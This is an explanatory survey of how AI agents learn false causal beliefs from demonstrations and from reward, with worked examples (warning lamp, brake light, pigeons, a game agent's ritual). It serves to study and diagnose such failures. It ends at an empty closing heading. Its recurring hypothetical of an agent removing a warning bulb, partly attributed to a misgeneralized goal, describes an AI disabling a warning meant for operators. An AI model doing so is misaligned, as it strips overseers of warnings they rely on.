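# Agents that act on false causal beliefs: how the beliefs form, how to find them and how to correct them

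## What a false causal model is and what it means for an agent to hold one

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them. A false causal model wrongly predicts the effects of some action or change. People often act on false causal models. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expected the bounty to reduce the number of cobras, but the number rose because people began to breed them for the money.

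Even skilled AI agents can go wrong in the same way. A false causal model often gives correct predictions as long as nobody disturbs its variables, so an agent may do well in training and for months afterwards before the error causes any harm.

### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment based on what it observes. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes this interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state of the world, updates its memory and picks an action, which helps determine the next state. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training, not a programmer, sets its weights.

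Imitation learning trains a policy on records of an expert at work. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a function from what the expert saw to what the expert did. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that this procedure ignores which part of the scene caused the expert to act, so a cloned driver may learn to brake in response to the brake light on the dashboard.

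Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent tries actions, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Some versions also learn a model of the environment and plan with it. Others, called model-free, only adjust the policy, and *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) cites them as proof that adaptive behaviour can arise without an explicit internal model. Many language-model agents are trained by both imitation and reinforcement. They first learn to continue human text, and later receive reward for good answers or finished tasks.

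### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X directly influences Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Each relationship has its own equation, such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter.

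An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable from outside. Suppose the knob is at high and someone forces the flame to low by some means that bypasses the gas. In the model, Flame = low replaces the equation for the flame, and the arrows into the flame disappear. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because changes travel only along the arrows, from cause to effect. By contrast, a cook who merely observes a low flame has good reason to think that the knob is at low.

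A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. The standard example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and brings on a storm, so storms follow low mercury, but nobody can cause a storm by tampering with the barometer.

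A causal model can be false because it has an extra arrow, as when someone believes the barometer causes the weather. It can also lack an arrow, as the governor's model lacked one from the bounty to snake breeding. Or an arrow may point the wrong way, as in the brake-light case, where the model's arrow runs from the light to braking even though braking switches on the light.

### The warning lamp

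Suppose a machine with a warning lamp and an automatic shutdown overheats on 20% of days. On those days, the lamp and the shutdown each activate with probability 0.9. On other days, each activates with probability 0.05. Neither affects the other, and they are independent given whether the machine overheats. Over 1,000 typical days, the counts are:

| | Days | Lamp on | Shutdown | Lamp on and shutdown |
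|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Not overheated | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 220 | 164 |

An observer who looks only at days with the lamp on finds a shutdown on 164 of 220:

P(shutdown | lamp on) = 164/220 ≈ 0.75

On the 780 days with the lamp off there are 56 shutdowns, a rate of about 0.07. The lamp looks like a powerful cause.

Now let someone wire the lamp so that it is always on. The wiring does nothing to the temperature. The machine still overheats on 200 days in 1,000, and the shutdowns follow the heat as before:

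P(shutdown | do(lamp on)) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22

The two results differ because they are based on different probabilities of overheating. Seeing the lamp on raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.82 (180 days out of 220), while switching the lamp on leaves it at 0.20.

An agent that is meant to prevent shutdowns and believes the lamp causes them will remove the bulb. According to its causal model, this should cut shutdowns from 22% of days to 7%, but the rate stays at 22% and the operators lose their warning. Keeping the machine cool instead would have cut the rate to 5%. The lamp fails a test of causation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts roughly as follows: if C really causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E.

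More days of the same record would not help an agent that sees only the lamp and the shutdown, because a model with an arrow from lamp to shutdown, and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.07, reproduces those two columns exactly. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the general point that the joint distribution of two variables does not usually reveal which way the arrow runs. Temperature readings would help, because the shutdown rate is 90% on overheated days and 5% on other days, whether the lamp is on or off. Philosophers say that the temperature "screens off" the lamp from the shutdown, and the agent could notice this by observation alone.

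An agent can sensibly use the lamp as a sign of heat and call a technician whenever it comes on. Problems arise when the agent tries to control the heat by switching the lamp, or when something other than heat begins to switch it.

### Three senses of holding a causal belief

Philosophers dispute whether a machine can believe anything. In practice, the sentence "the agent believes that the lamp causes the shutdown" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

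One way for an agent to hold a causal belief is to behave as if it were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this reading in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. Halpern and Piermont (2024) make the idea exact for causal beliefs in *Subjective Causality*. They proved that if a decision maker's preferences among interventions obey certain axioms, an observer can construct a causal model, a set of probabilities and a set of utilities that account for those preferences. They also worked out when the causal model is unique. In the machine room, the sign of the false belief would be indifference between "remove the bulb" and "remove the bulb and block the shutdown". An agent that dislikes shutdowns and is certain that a dark lamp prevents them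 sees no advantage in also blocking the shutdown.

Real agents fit the behavioural reading less neatly, but it holds up fairly well for strong language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then tested whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. It ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. Most of these beliefs are about facts, such as whether a player is the werewolf, rather than the effects of actions. The forecasts come closer to causal belief because the model has to judge which of two experimental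 conditions will produce the higher result.

A process much simpler than thought can produce this kind of behaviour. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. For the first agent, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the pill was on, while the second agent saw every combination. When the pill was on the left and the experimenters only observed, both agents went left 99.6% of the time. When the experimenters placed it there independently of the floor, the second agent still went left 99.6% of the time, but the first did so only 53.6% of the time, close to chance. The first agent acts as if the floor determines where the reward is, though it may not represent that claim internally.

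In the second sense, the agent has an internal state that represents the claim, and it uses that state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria. A simple function, often a linear one, must recover the relevant state of the world from the network's internal activity. No equally simple function may recover it from the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned nothing of its own. Under these criteria, good performance alone is not enough, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, and it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. It also matters whether the network uses what it represents. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. When researchers edited the network's internal record of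 the board but left the list of past moves unchanged, its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board.

However, Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A network could meet their criteria for representing "the lamp is on" and "the machine has shut down" without representing that the first causes the second. Evidence for an internal causal belief is therefore harder to get than evidence for an internal map.

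In the third sense, the agent states the belief when someone asks, or writes it in its reasoning. This is the easiest evidence to collect. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models state are fairly good measures of the belief that best predicts their choices. But a self-report can rest on signals that are merely correlated with the internal state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training in introspection produces such reports.

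The behavioural sense matters most for judging danger, since the bulb is gone whether or not the agent could have explained why. It is also the easiest to examine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates an agent's subjective causal model from the objective one that describes its environment. It acknowledges that the subjective model of a real AI system is difficult to examine, so it works from behaviour under interventions instead. A claim about a language model's beliefs should also specify the situation it covers, because Smith and colleagues warn that a change of context modifies such a model's beliefs far more easily than those of a person or an animal.

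### What "confidently" adds

An agent can lean towards a false model and still be open to correction. Halpern and colleagues represent an agent's causal beliefs by assigning a probability to each of many possible models. After each observation, the agent scales each model's probability by how likely that model made the observation. An agent counts as confident here when it gives the alternatives low probability and doesn't try to test them.

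The lamp example shows how the two parts interact. Suppose the agent starts with 99% on "the lamp causes the shutdown" and 1% on "heat causes both", which is the true model. Passive records of the lamp and the shutdown never change these figures, because both models fit them equally well. If the agent removes the bulb and counts shutdowns, the lamp model predicts them on 7% of days and the heat model on 22%. Each shutdown then favours the heat model by about three to one, while each quiet day slightly favours the lamp model. On average, the odds take about forty days to become even. An agent that started with 0% on the heat model would never reach even odds by this rule.

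An agent can keep a false belief that one day's experiment would disprove if it never runs the experiment. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They have never skipped a day, so every sunrise has been consistent with their model. Lange and Kording describe the opposite habit, hypothesis-driven exploration, in which an agent thinks of rival explanations and then chooses the action whose result is most likely to distinguish between them.

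### False belief, wrong goal, lack of skill

Smith and colleagues treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. A strange action alone therefore does not reveal a false belief.

An agent with a wrong goal may understand the machine perfectly. If training rewarded it for a dark lamp, removing the bulb serves its goal. One would then suspect goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

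An agent may have the right goal and the right model and still fail to work the cooling valve because it lacks skill. Such failures tend to show up early and in familiar conditions, whereas a false causal model can stay hidden until conditions change. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which does nearly as well as possible across a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model. Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not itself alter the environment, such as prediction, so it does not apply to the agent with the bulb in its hand. For the tasks it does cover, the proof implies that an agent with a seriously wrong model must do worse than it could have under some change.

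### The order of work

An investigator who suspects that an agent holds a false causal belief can begin by listing the variables it might have mistaken for causes. The list depends on how the agent learned, and in the machine room it would include the lamp and anything else that correlates with heat. The investigator then asks whether the agent's own experience will correct each mistake, because an error that a month of normal operation will expose is less urgent than one that the agent's habits keep it from discovering. To test for the mistakes that will persist, the investigator sets the suspected variable, holds everything else fixed and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the belief needs correcting, through different training data, a different reward or better information. Correction may miss something, so the agent also needs safeguards in use, such as a rule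 that it may not disable a warning device until a person has agreed.

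## False causes learned from demonstrations

An imitator can learn false causes from anything it observes during training. The possible false causes are the inputs that varied with the expert's action in the demonstrations but that the expert did not use. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup. If a bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, "go to the cup" and "go to the spot beside the bowl" fit the data equally well. When they tried existing training methods on this task, the robot could learn to rely on the bowl and then be unable to make coffee once the bowl was gone.

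Six kinds of input are worth checking:

| Input | Example | Why it goes with the expert's action | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the action | Brake light | Braking switches it on | The agent now controls the brake |
| Traces of earlier actions | Speed, past positions | Experts mostly carry on with what they are doing | The agent makes a mistake of its own |
| The robot's own pose | Joint angles | Each pose led to the same movement | Someone raises the table |
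| Neighbours of the target | Bowl beside the cup | They always appeared together | Someone removes the bowl |
| The scene or the wording | A familiar layout, an object's name | Each went with one task or one place | Someone moves the object or asks for another |
| The agent's own choices | Which box it opened | The expert chose with knowledge the agent lacks | The agent guesses |

The strength of an input's correlation with the expert's action doesn't help identify the true causes. In MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each of three inputs gave about the expert's action. The two true causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the false one gave 0.65. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits when the researchers took the previous state and action into account, because the current state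 follows from those two. A standard statistical search for causes would therefore have rejected every input. The researchers concluded that finding the causes in such cases requires intervention.

How easily a policy can learn an input is a better guide to whether it will rely on that input than how well the input predicts the right action. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) considers a picking robot whose training images always pair an object with the same background texture. The policy may rely on the texture if that is easier to learn, even when the object's shape and position predict the right action better. It therefore makes sense to check simple, conspicuous inputs first.

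### How the correlation breaks

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. It arises from the sequence of actions and observations. At each moment, some variables in the state influence the expert's next action, and de Haan and colleagues call the others nuisance variables. The previous state and action influence both kinds of variable, and they influence the next action through its true causes. The past is therefore a confounder that makes nuisance variables correlate with actions they do not cause.

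In the brake-light case, a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes and the light comes on. A moment later the pedestrian is still there, so the driver keeps braking, now with the light on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of both the braking and the light.

The false belief can go unnoticed during training because it causes few errors on the recordings. Suppose the recordings alternate between 180 frames of driving and 20 frames of braking, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on differs from the driver's actions in only two frames out of 200: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after braking, when the light is still on. The policy is 99% accurate on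 these recordings and on held-out ones, because the same driver produced both.

When the policy drives the car, the light is off, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. It still does not brake when a pedestrian appears, because its rule depends on the light. In the recordings, the driver switched on the light by braking for the pedestrian, but now there is no driver to do that. The policy therefore fails at the one frame in each stretch where braking has to begin.

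The same numbers show the gap between observing and intervening:

P(driver brakes | light on) = 19/20 = 0.95

P(driver brakes | do(light on)) = 20/200 = 0.10

If someone switched the brake indicator light on by hand, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians. Training fits the probability that the driver brakes given that the light is on, but safe driving depends on the probability that the driver brakes when someone switches the light on. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any learner that correctly predicts the expert's action under every intervention on the state must have the right causal graph.

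The light rule also fails in the other direction, since a car that has begun to brake will never stop braking. Cloned driving policies showed a similar fault, called the inertia problem. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) describe simulated cars that halted, for example at a traffic light, and then often stayed there. They point out that the obvious correction, more throttle, makes collisions more likely.

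### The experiments of 2019

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced causal confusion in five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two imitators with identical networks on the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, one imitator received the expert's previous action as an extra number in the state, and the other received random noise instead. In the Atari games, one saw the previous action as a small symbol on the screen, and the other saw the unaltered screen.

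Imitators trained with and without the previous action both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the score of the imitator without the previous action approached the expert's, while the other imitator needed far more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the extra symbol predicted the expert's held-out moves better (it had a lower validation loss) but played worse.

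The researchers had added these nuisance variables themselves. For a more natural case, they used results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which studied driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang's group trained policies on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system, then tested them at eight unfamiliar locations, with ten runs of about ten minutes at each. Some policies were also given the car's recent path, drawn onto an overhead view of the road. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's held-out actions, so lower is better.

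| | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

The path made the policy better at predicting the expert but much worse at driving. The collision counts varied widely (the reported spread is 5.72 with the path and 2.55 without it), so this comparison would be weak evidence on its own. But Wang and colleagues also trained a version whose overhead view always had north at the top, and adding the path to that version lowered perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 and raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60.

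Wang's group attributed the result to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, while de Haan's group took it as strong evidence of causal confusion. The table shows that the history did harm, but it does not show which feature of the history the policy was using.

### When an agent takes its own choice as evidence

In the brake-light case, the imitator could see what the driver acted on, but experts often act on information that the imitator cannot see. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert observed from those that nobody observed. In its example, an imitator learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The pricing experts knew about seasons and events that the records leave out. Operating costs also affected the prices, but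 the experts did not know these costs when they set their margins. A naive imitator will mistake some of the price changes caused by costs for the experts' decisions.

An agent can make a stranger error when the expert it learned from knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. It affects sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A developer can turn a sequence model into an agent by training it on records of an expert's actions and observations, then repeatedly having it generate the next action and adding that action to the sequence.

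In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one. The model sees the expert's choices and their results but never learns where the prize was beforehand. Now the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like any other item in the record, Bayes' rule gives:

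P(prize in 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model has become certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. In the records, a choice of box 1 really was proof that the prize was there, because the expert's knowledge had caused the choice. A random pick has no such cause. Treating it as an intervention removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, and the probability stays where it was:

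P(prize in 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = 0.5

Opening the box shows the model what is inside, but a false belief lasts longer when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the expert picks the right box 95% of the time, and the model can't see inside the boxes but has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The model picks box 1, and the sensor reports a frog. Conditioning on its own choice multiplies the odds in favour of box 1 by 19, and the sensor reading divides them by 4, so the model gives box 1 an 83% probability of holding the prize. It will probably pick box 1 again. After a second pick and a second report of a frog, the probability rises to 96%. A model that treated its picks as interventions would put it at 6%.

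*Shaking the foundations* shows the same pattern in a simulated gambling task, where an imitator had twenty rounds to find the best of several slot-machine arms. When it conditioned on its past choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. In one of those runs, it pulled the same poor arm 19 times, although only five of the twenty rounds paid out. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms and came to favour the best one in all three runs. These six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how common it is.

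Self-delusion does little harm when observations soon reveal what the expert knew, and none when the agent can see that information from the start. A larger model or more recordings of the same kind will not remove self-delusion, because the expert's choices in the recordings are linked to the hidden variable. Ortega's group proposes remedies that require either assumptions about the hidden variable or an expert who can respond to the agent's own choices.

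Language models also take their own earlier output as input, and some of their failures look similar. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models on slot-machine problems with ten arms. Gemma2 2B became more likely to choose an action the more often it appeared in the context, even when its reward was low. The 27B version mostly avoided this, but it too readily kept choosing the best arm it had already tried. In longer tasks, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own past errors, an effect it calls "self-conditioning". The model can sustain the task for longer when older turns are removed from the context. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect does not depend on model size, but it disappears when models reason at length before answering.

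Self-delusion would explain these results if the model treats its earlier mistakes as evidence of what kind of author is writing. A tendency to repeat whatever is in the context would also explain them.

### Robots since 2025

Later work complicates the 2019 explanation that imitators fail by copying past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this copying in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one alone, first on the expert's runs and then on the policy's, and divided the first error by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from its previous ones than the expert's are. Older policies, trained by regression, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, a newer type that turns random noise into a movement step by step, had ratios far below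 1, yet they still succeeded less often when given a history of observations.

*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked for another explanation. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places after every press, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. The researchers also trained the policy's vision network to encode this count. The network became more accurate on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

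The number of presses is a true cause of the right next action, so the network must have been inferring it from the wrong signs. Elapsed time could be one, since it tracks the count closely as long as nobody misses a button. Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to the experts' demonstrations, which contain only a tiny share of the histories a robot can run into and few that include mistakes. This account is compatible with causal confusion, because the missing histories are the ones in which the false sign would not have matched the true count.

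A robot's reading of its own position can also mislead it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, taught a real arm to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. The arm succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but failed in all 30 at 72 cm and all 30 at 90 cm. When the researchers manually shifted the arm's position reading to compensate for the change in table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at each height. The pen and the holder were visible throughout, but the arm's movements depended on where its hand had been during training.

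Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, may also learn false causes from demonstrations. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) observes that the image in LIBERO's training data almost determines the instruction, so a policy can do well without using the words. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes the result as causal confusion, in which the policy responds to prominent objects or familiar layouts instead of the instruction.

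Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) distinguished two such false models in six systems. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five systems closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, and the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. To find out why, they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three systems went to the target of the scene's original task, as if the scene determined the destination. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had been in training, as if the object's name determined the destination.

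π0.5 had not lost sight of the object. When the researchers moved it, the model's internal attention from the object's name shifted to the new position. Blocking the route by which the instruction acts through the image cut successful reaches from 29 to 0 out of 200, on a stricter count. Blocking the direct route from instruction to movement raised them from 29 to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct route. An agent can therefore represent the relevant fact correctly, and even make some use of it, while an old association usually decides what it does.

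These models do use the language in their instructions. When *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced the instructions for four robot policies with random sentences, all four succeeded less often. Replacing only the nouns generally reduced success by less, and the size of the drop depended on the task.

Some of the published scores also need to be read with care. LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark, moves objects and changes instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's released code gave policies the old instruction but graded them on the new one. With this fixed, π0.5 scored 11% on one set of changed instructions, while a scripted program that was given the objects' positions scored 90%. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 1% for the same model on that kind of change, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

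Newer systems do considerably better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* reports 45% for its own policy across eight LIBERO-PRO test sets, against 11% for π0.5. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reached 71% by training a language model to plan for the robot, compared with 50% for the robot policy alone.

### Driving since 2025

In driving, the problem now centres on ego status, the car's own speed and other measures of its motion. A car's present motion is a good predictor of where it will be in the next few seconds, whatever is on the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces the fault to designs that feed ego status straight into the planner, which can then rely on it instead of understanding the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that systems given only ego status and navigation instructions can achieve competitive driving scores, and describes shortcut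 learning as an open challenge.

If a planner can score competitively without seeing the road, a good score from a planner with cameras is weak evidence that it uses them. Adding a language model that explains the driving does not settle whether the planner uses its cameras, because any improvement might come from shortcuts in the language itself, as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* argues.

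### Warning signs

The clearest sign of a false cause is that an extra input makes an agent better at predicting the expert on held-out demonstrations but worse when it acts for itself. A developer can test for this by training two agents that differ only in that input and comparing them on both measures. Ordinary overfitting would usually make the held-out predictions worse too, so this pattern suggests that the agent relies on a cue that works only while the expert is in control. The Pong imitator and the Grand Theft Auto policies both showed this pattern. The password robot's case was similar, but it received an extra training signal instead of an extra input, and its improvement on expert runs was in counting the buttons pressed.

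A held-out score is more informative when the developer calculates it separately for different moments in the drive. In the invented example, the light-following policy is right in 99% of frames but wrong in every frame where braking begins. Measuring accuracy at the points where the expert changes action would have revealed this failure before the policy was used to drive.

Other signs appear once the agent is running. It may keep doing what it was already doing, like the car that stays stopped or the gambler that keeps pulling a poor arm. Its actions may be easier to predict from its previous ones than the expert's are. It may perform just as well without information that the task requires, such as the view of the road. Or it may move smoothly and competently towards where the object used to be.

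None of this needs to show in familiar conditions. Zhao's robot arm had a perfect record until someone changed the height of the table.

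## False causes learned from reward

A reinforcement learning agent can learn a false cause without an expert to mislead it, because a reward can follow an action without depending on it. Psychologists were debating what animals learn from such rewards decades before researchers trained neural networks to play games.

### Skinner's pigeons

B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Nothing a bird did affected when the food came. Six of the eight birds still developed routines so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage.

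Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. A bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the hopper appeared, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding. Short intervals should work best, because the bird has less time to turn to other activities. An established routine could continue after the food stopped. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after Skinner switched off the clock that controlled the feedings.

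Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food. In this technical sense, superstition is behaviour that an agent keeps up because reward happened to follow it, although the behaviour does not cause the reward.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what each pigeon did in every second between feedings. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor, and these "interim activities" differed from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, each bird settled into a "terminal response" that lasted until the food came. In all four birds, this response eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food magazine.

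Accidental reinforcement does not explain the interim activities, because they rarely coincided with food. It also does not explain how the pecking arose. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food magazine than on anything else, and food followed this behaviour more often than any other. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened the behaviour, but the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking instead. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that one bird had spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the magazine. Between its seventh and eighth sessions, it switched to pecking at the wall, which it had not done before.

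Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that food arriving at a predictable time prompts food-related behaviour before it comes, so pigeons, which peck at food, start pecking early. In their account, reward then selects among behaviours that the situation has already prompted. They did not think anticipation of food explained every case, since other laboratories had seen birds keep up other routines for long periods.

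Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran a series of experiments to settle the disagreement. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a review by Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), reports that the birds mostly stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed against the wall around the hopper instead of pecking, but that they behaved much like one another. They did much the same even when standing near the hopper just before a feeding was due cancelled that feeding, which should have weakened any habit that food was sustaining. The review finds little convincing evidence for accidental reinforcement in animals or people. In one of the human studies it covers, only 3 of 20 students developed a consistent superstition about levers that did nothing. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, however, quotes Skinner as "quite sure" of his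 original observation, which he had repeated many times.

People readily come to feel in control of random rewards. In *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment* (Lu, Teng and Zhang, 2024), 281 participants typed sequences of keys for 100 rounds and received rewards that did not depend on what they typed. Participants felt more in control when rewards were more common, up to a reward rate of about 50%. They also tried a narrower range of sequences as the reward rate rose, so they had less chance of noticing that other sequences worked just as well.

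The pigeon dispute suggests a way to investigate the origin of a pointless habit in an AI agent: training the agent again from different random starts. If a lucky reward created the habit, a new run should usually produce a different one. If every run produces the same habit, it more likely comes from the environment or from tendencies the agent already had.

### One lucky reward

A very simple learner can get stuck in the way Skinner described. It keeps a value for each action, which is its running estimate of the reward that the action brings, and updates the value after each try:

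new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

The 0.5 is the learning rate. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on a random 20% of steps, whatever the learner does. The learner has two actions, A and B, which both start with a value of 0. It is greedy, so it always takes the action with the higher value and chooses at random when the values are equal.

Both values stay at 0 until the first reward. Suppose it follows A:

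| What follows A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.53125 | 0 |

Each failure halves the value of A but never brings it to 0, so the learner never tries B again, even after a hundred failures in a row.

In the long run, the value of A averages 0.2, which is correct. The mistake is in the value of B:

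P(reward | do(A)) = P(reward | do(B)) = 0.2

The learner behaves as if B brought no reward, and no number of further tries of A can correct that. The trap also depends on the starting values. If both actions started at 1, the first failure of A would lower its value to 0.5 and the learner would try B.

Random exploration can end the learner's preference for A. Suppose that on 10% of steps the learner ignores the values and picks an action at random. It then tries B on 5% of steps, and it takes about 100 steps on average for one of those tries to coincide with a reward. The value of B then jumps from 0 to about 0.5, and the learner now prefers B unless a reward also followed its most recent choice of A.

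The learner has only replaced one false belief with another, because a learning rate of 0.5 makes each value depend mostly on the last few results. A learner that averages all its results is more accurate, and after 50 tries of B its estimate will typically be within about 0.06 of the true value of 0.2. Exploration provides the missing comparison, but the learner also has to base its estimates on enough of the results.

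### A ritual in a video game

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) reported a similar habit in a neural network in *"Superstition" in the Network*. They trained A2C, then a widely used reinforcement learning method, on four games they had designed to mislead learners. In one game, Invest, the player collects coins and can give some to a banker, who disappears and later returns with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90.

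All five trained agents used only the green banker. After investing, they ran to a corner on the far right, waited there for the payout, then ran back and invested again. Some always went to the top corner and others to the bottom one. The corner had no effect on the payout, and the trip took time the agent could have used to reinvest.

Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent had wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the payout arrived. The walk takes roughly as long as the green banker's delay, so reaching the corner predicted the payout well. The agents had also learned to avoid the slower bankers because investing had an immediate cost. If this explanation is right, their causal model had an extra arrow from the corner to the payout and lacked the arrows from the red and blue bankers to their later payouts.

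The agents chose different corners in different runs, which is consistent with reward having reinforced the habit by accident. But the researchers inferred the superstition from scores and videos, and did not block the corner to see what the agents would do. The agents may instead have been using the walk to keep time. They averaged 69.6 points, beating five of the six planning programs that the researchers tried. The best program scored 190.12.

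### Random rewards for language models

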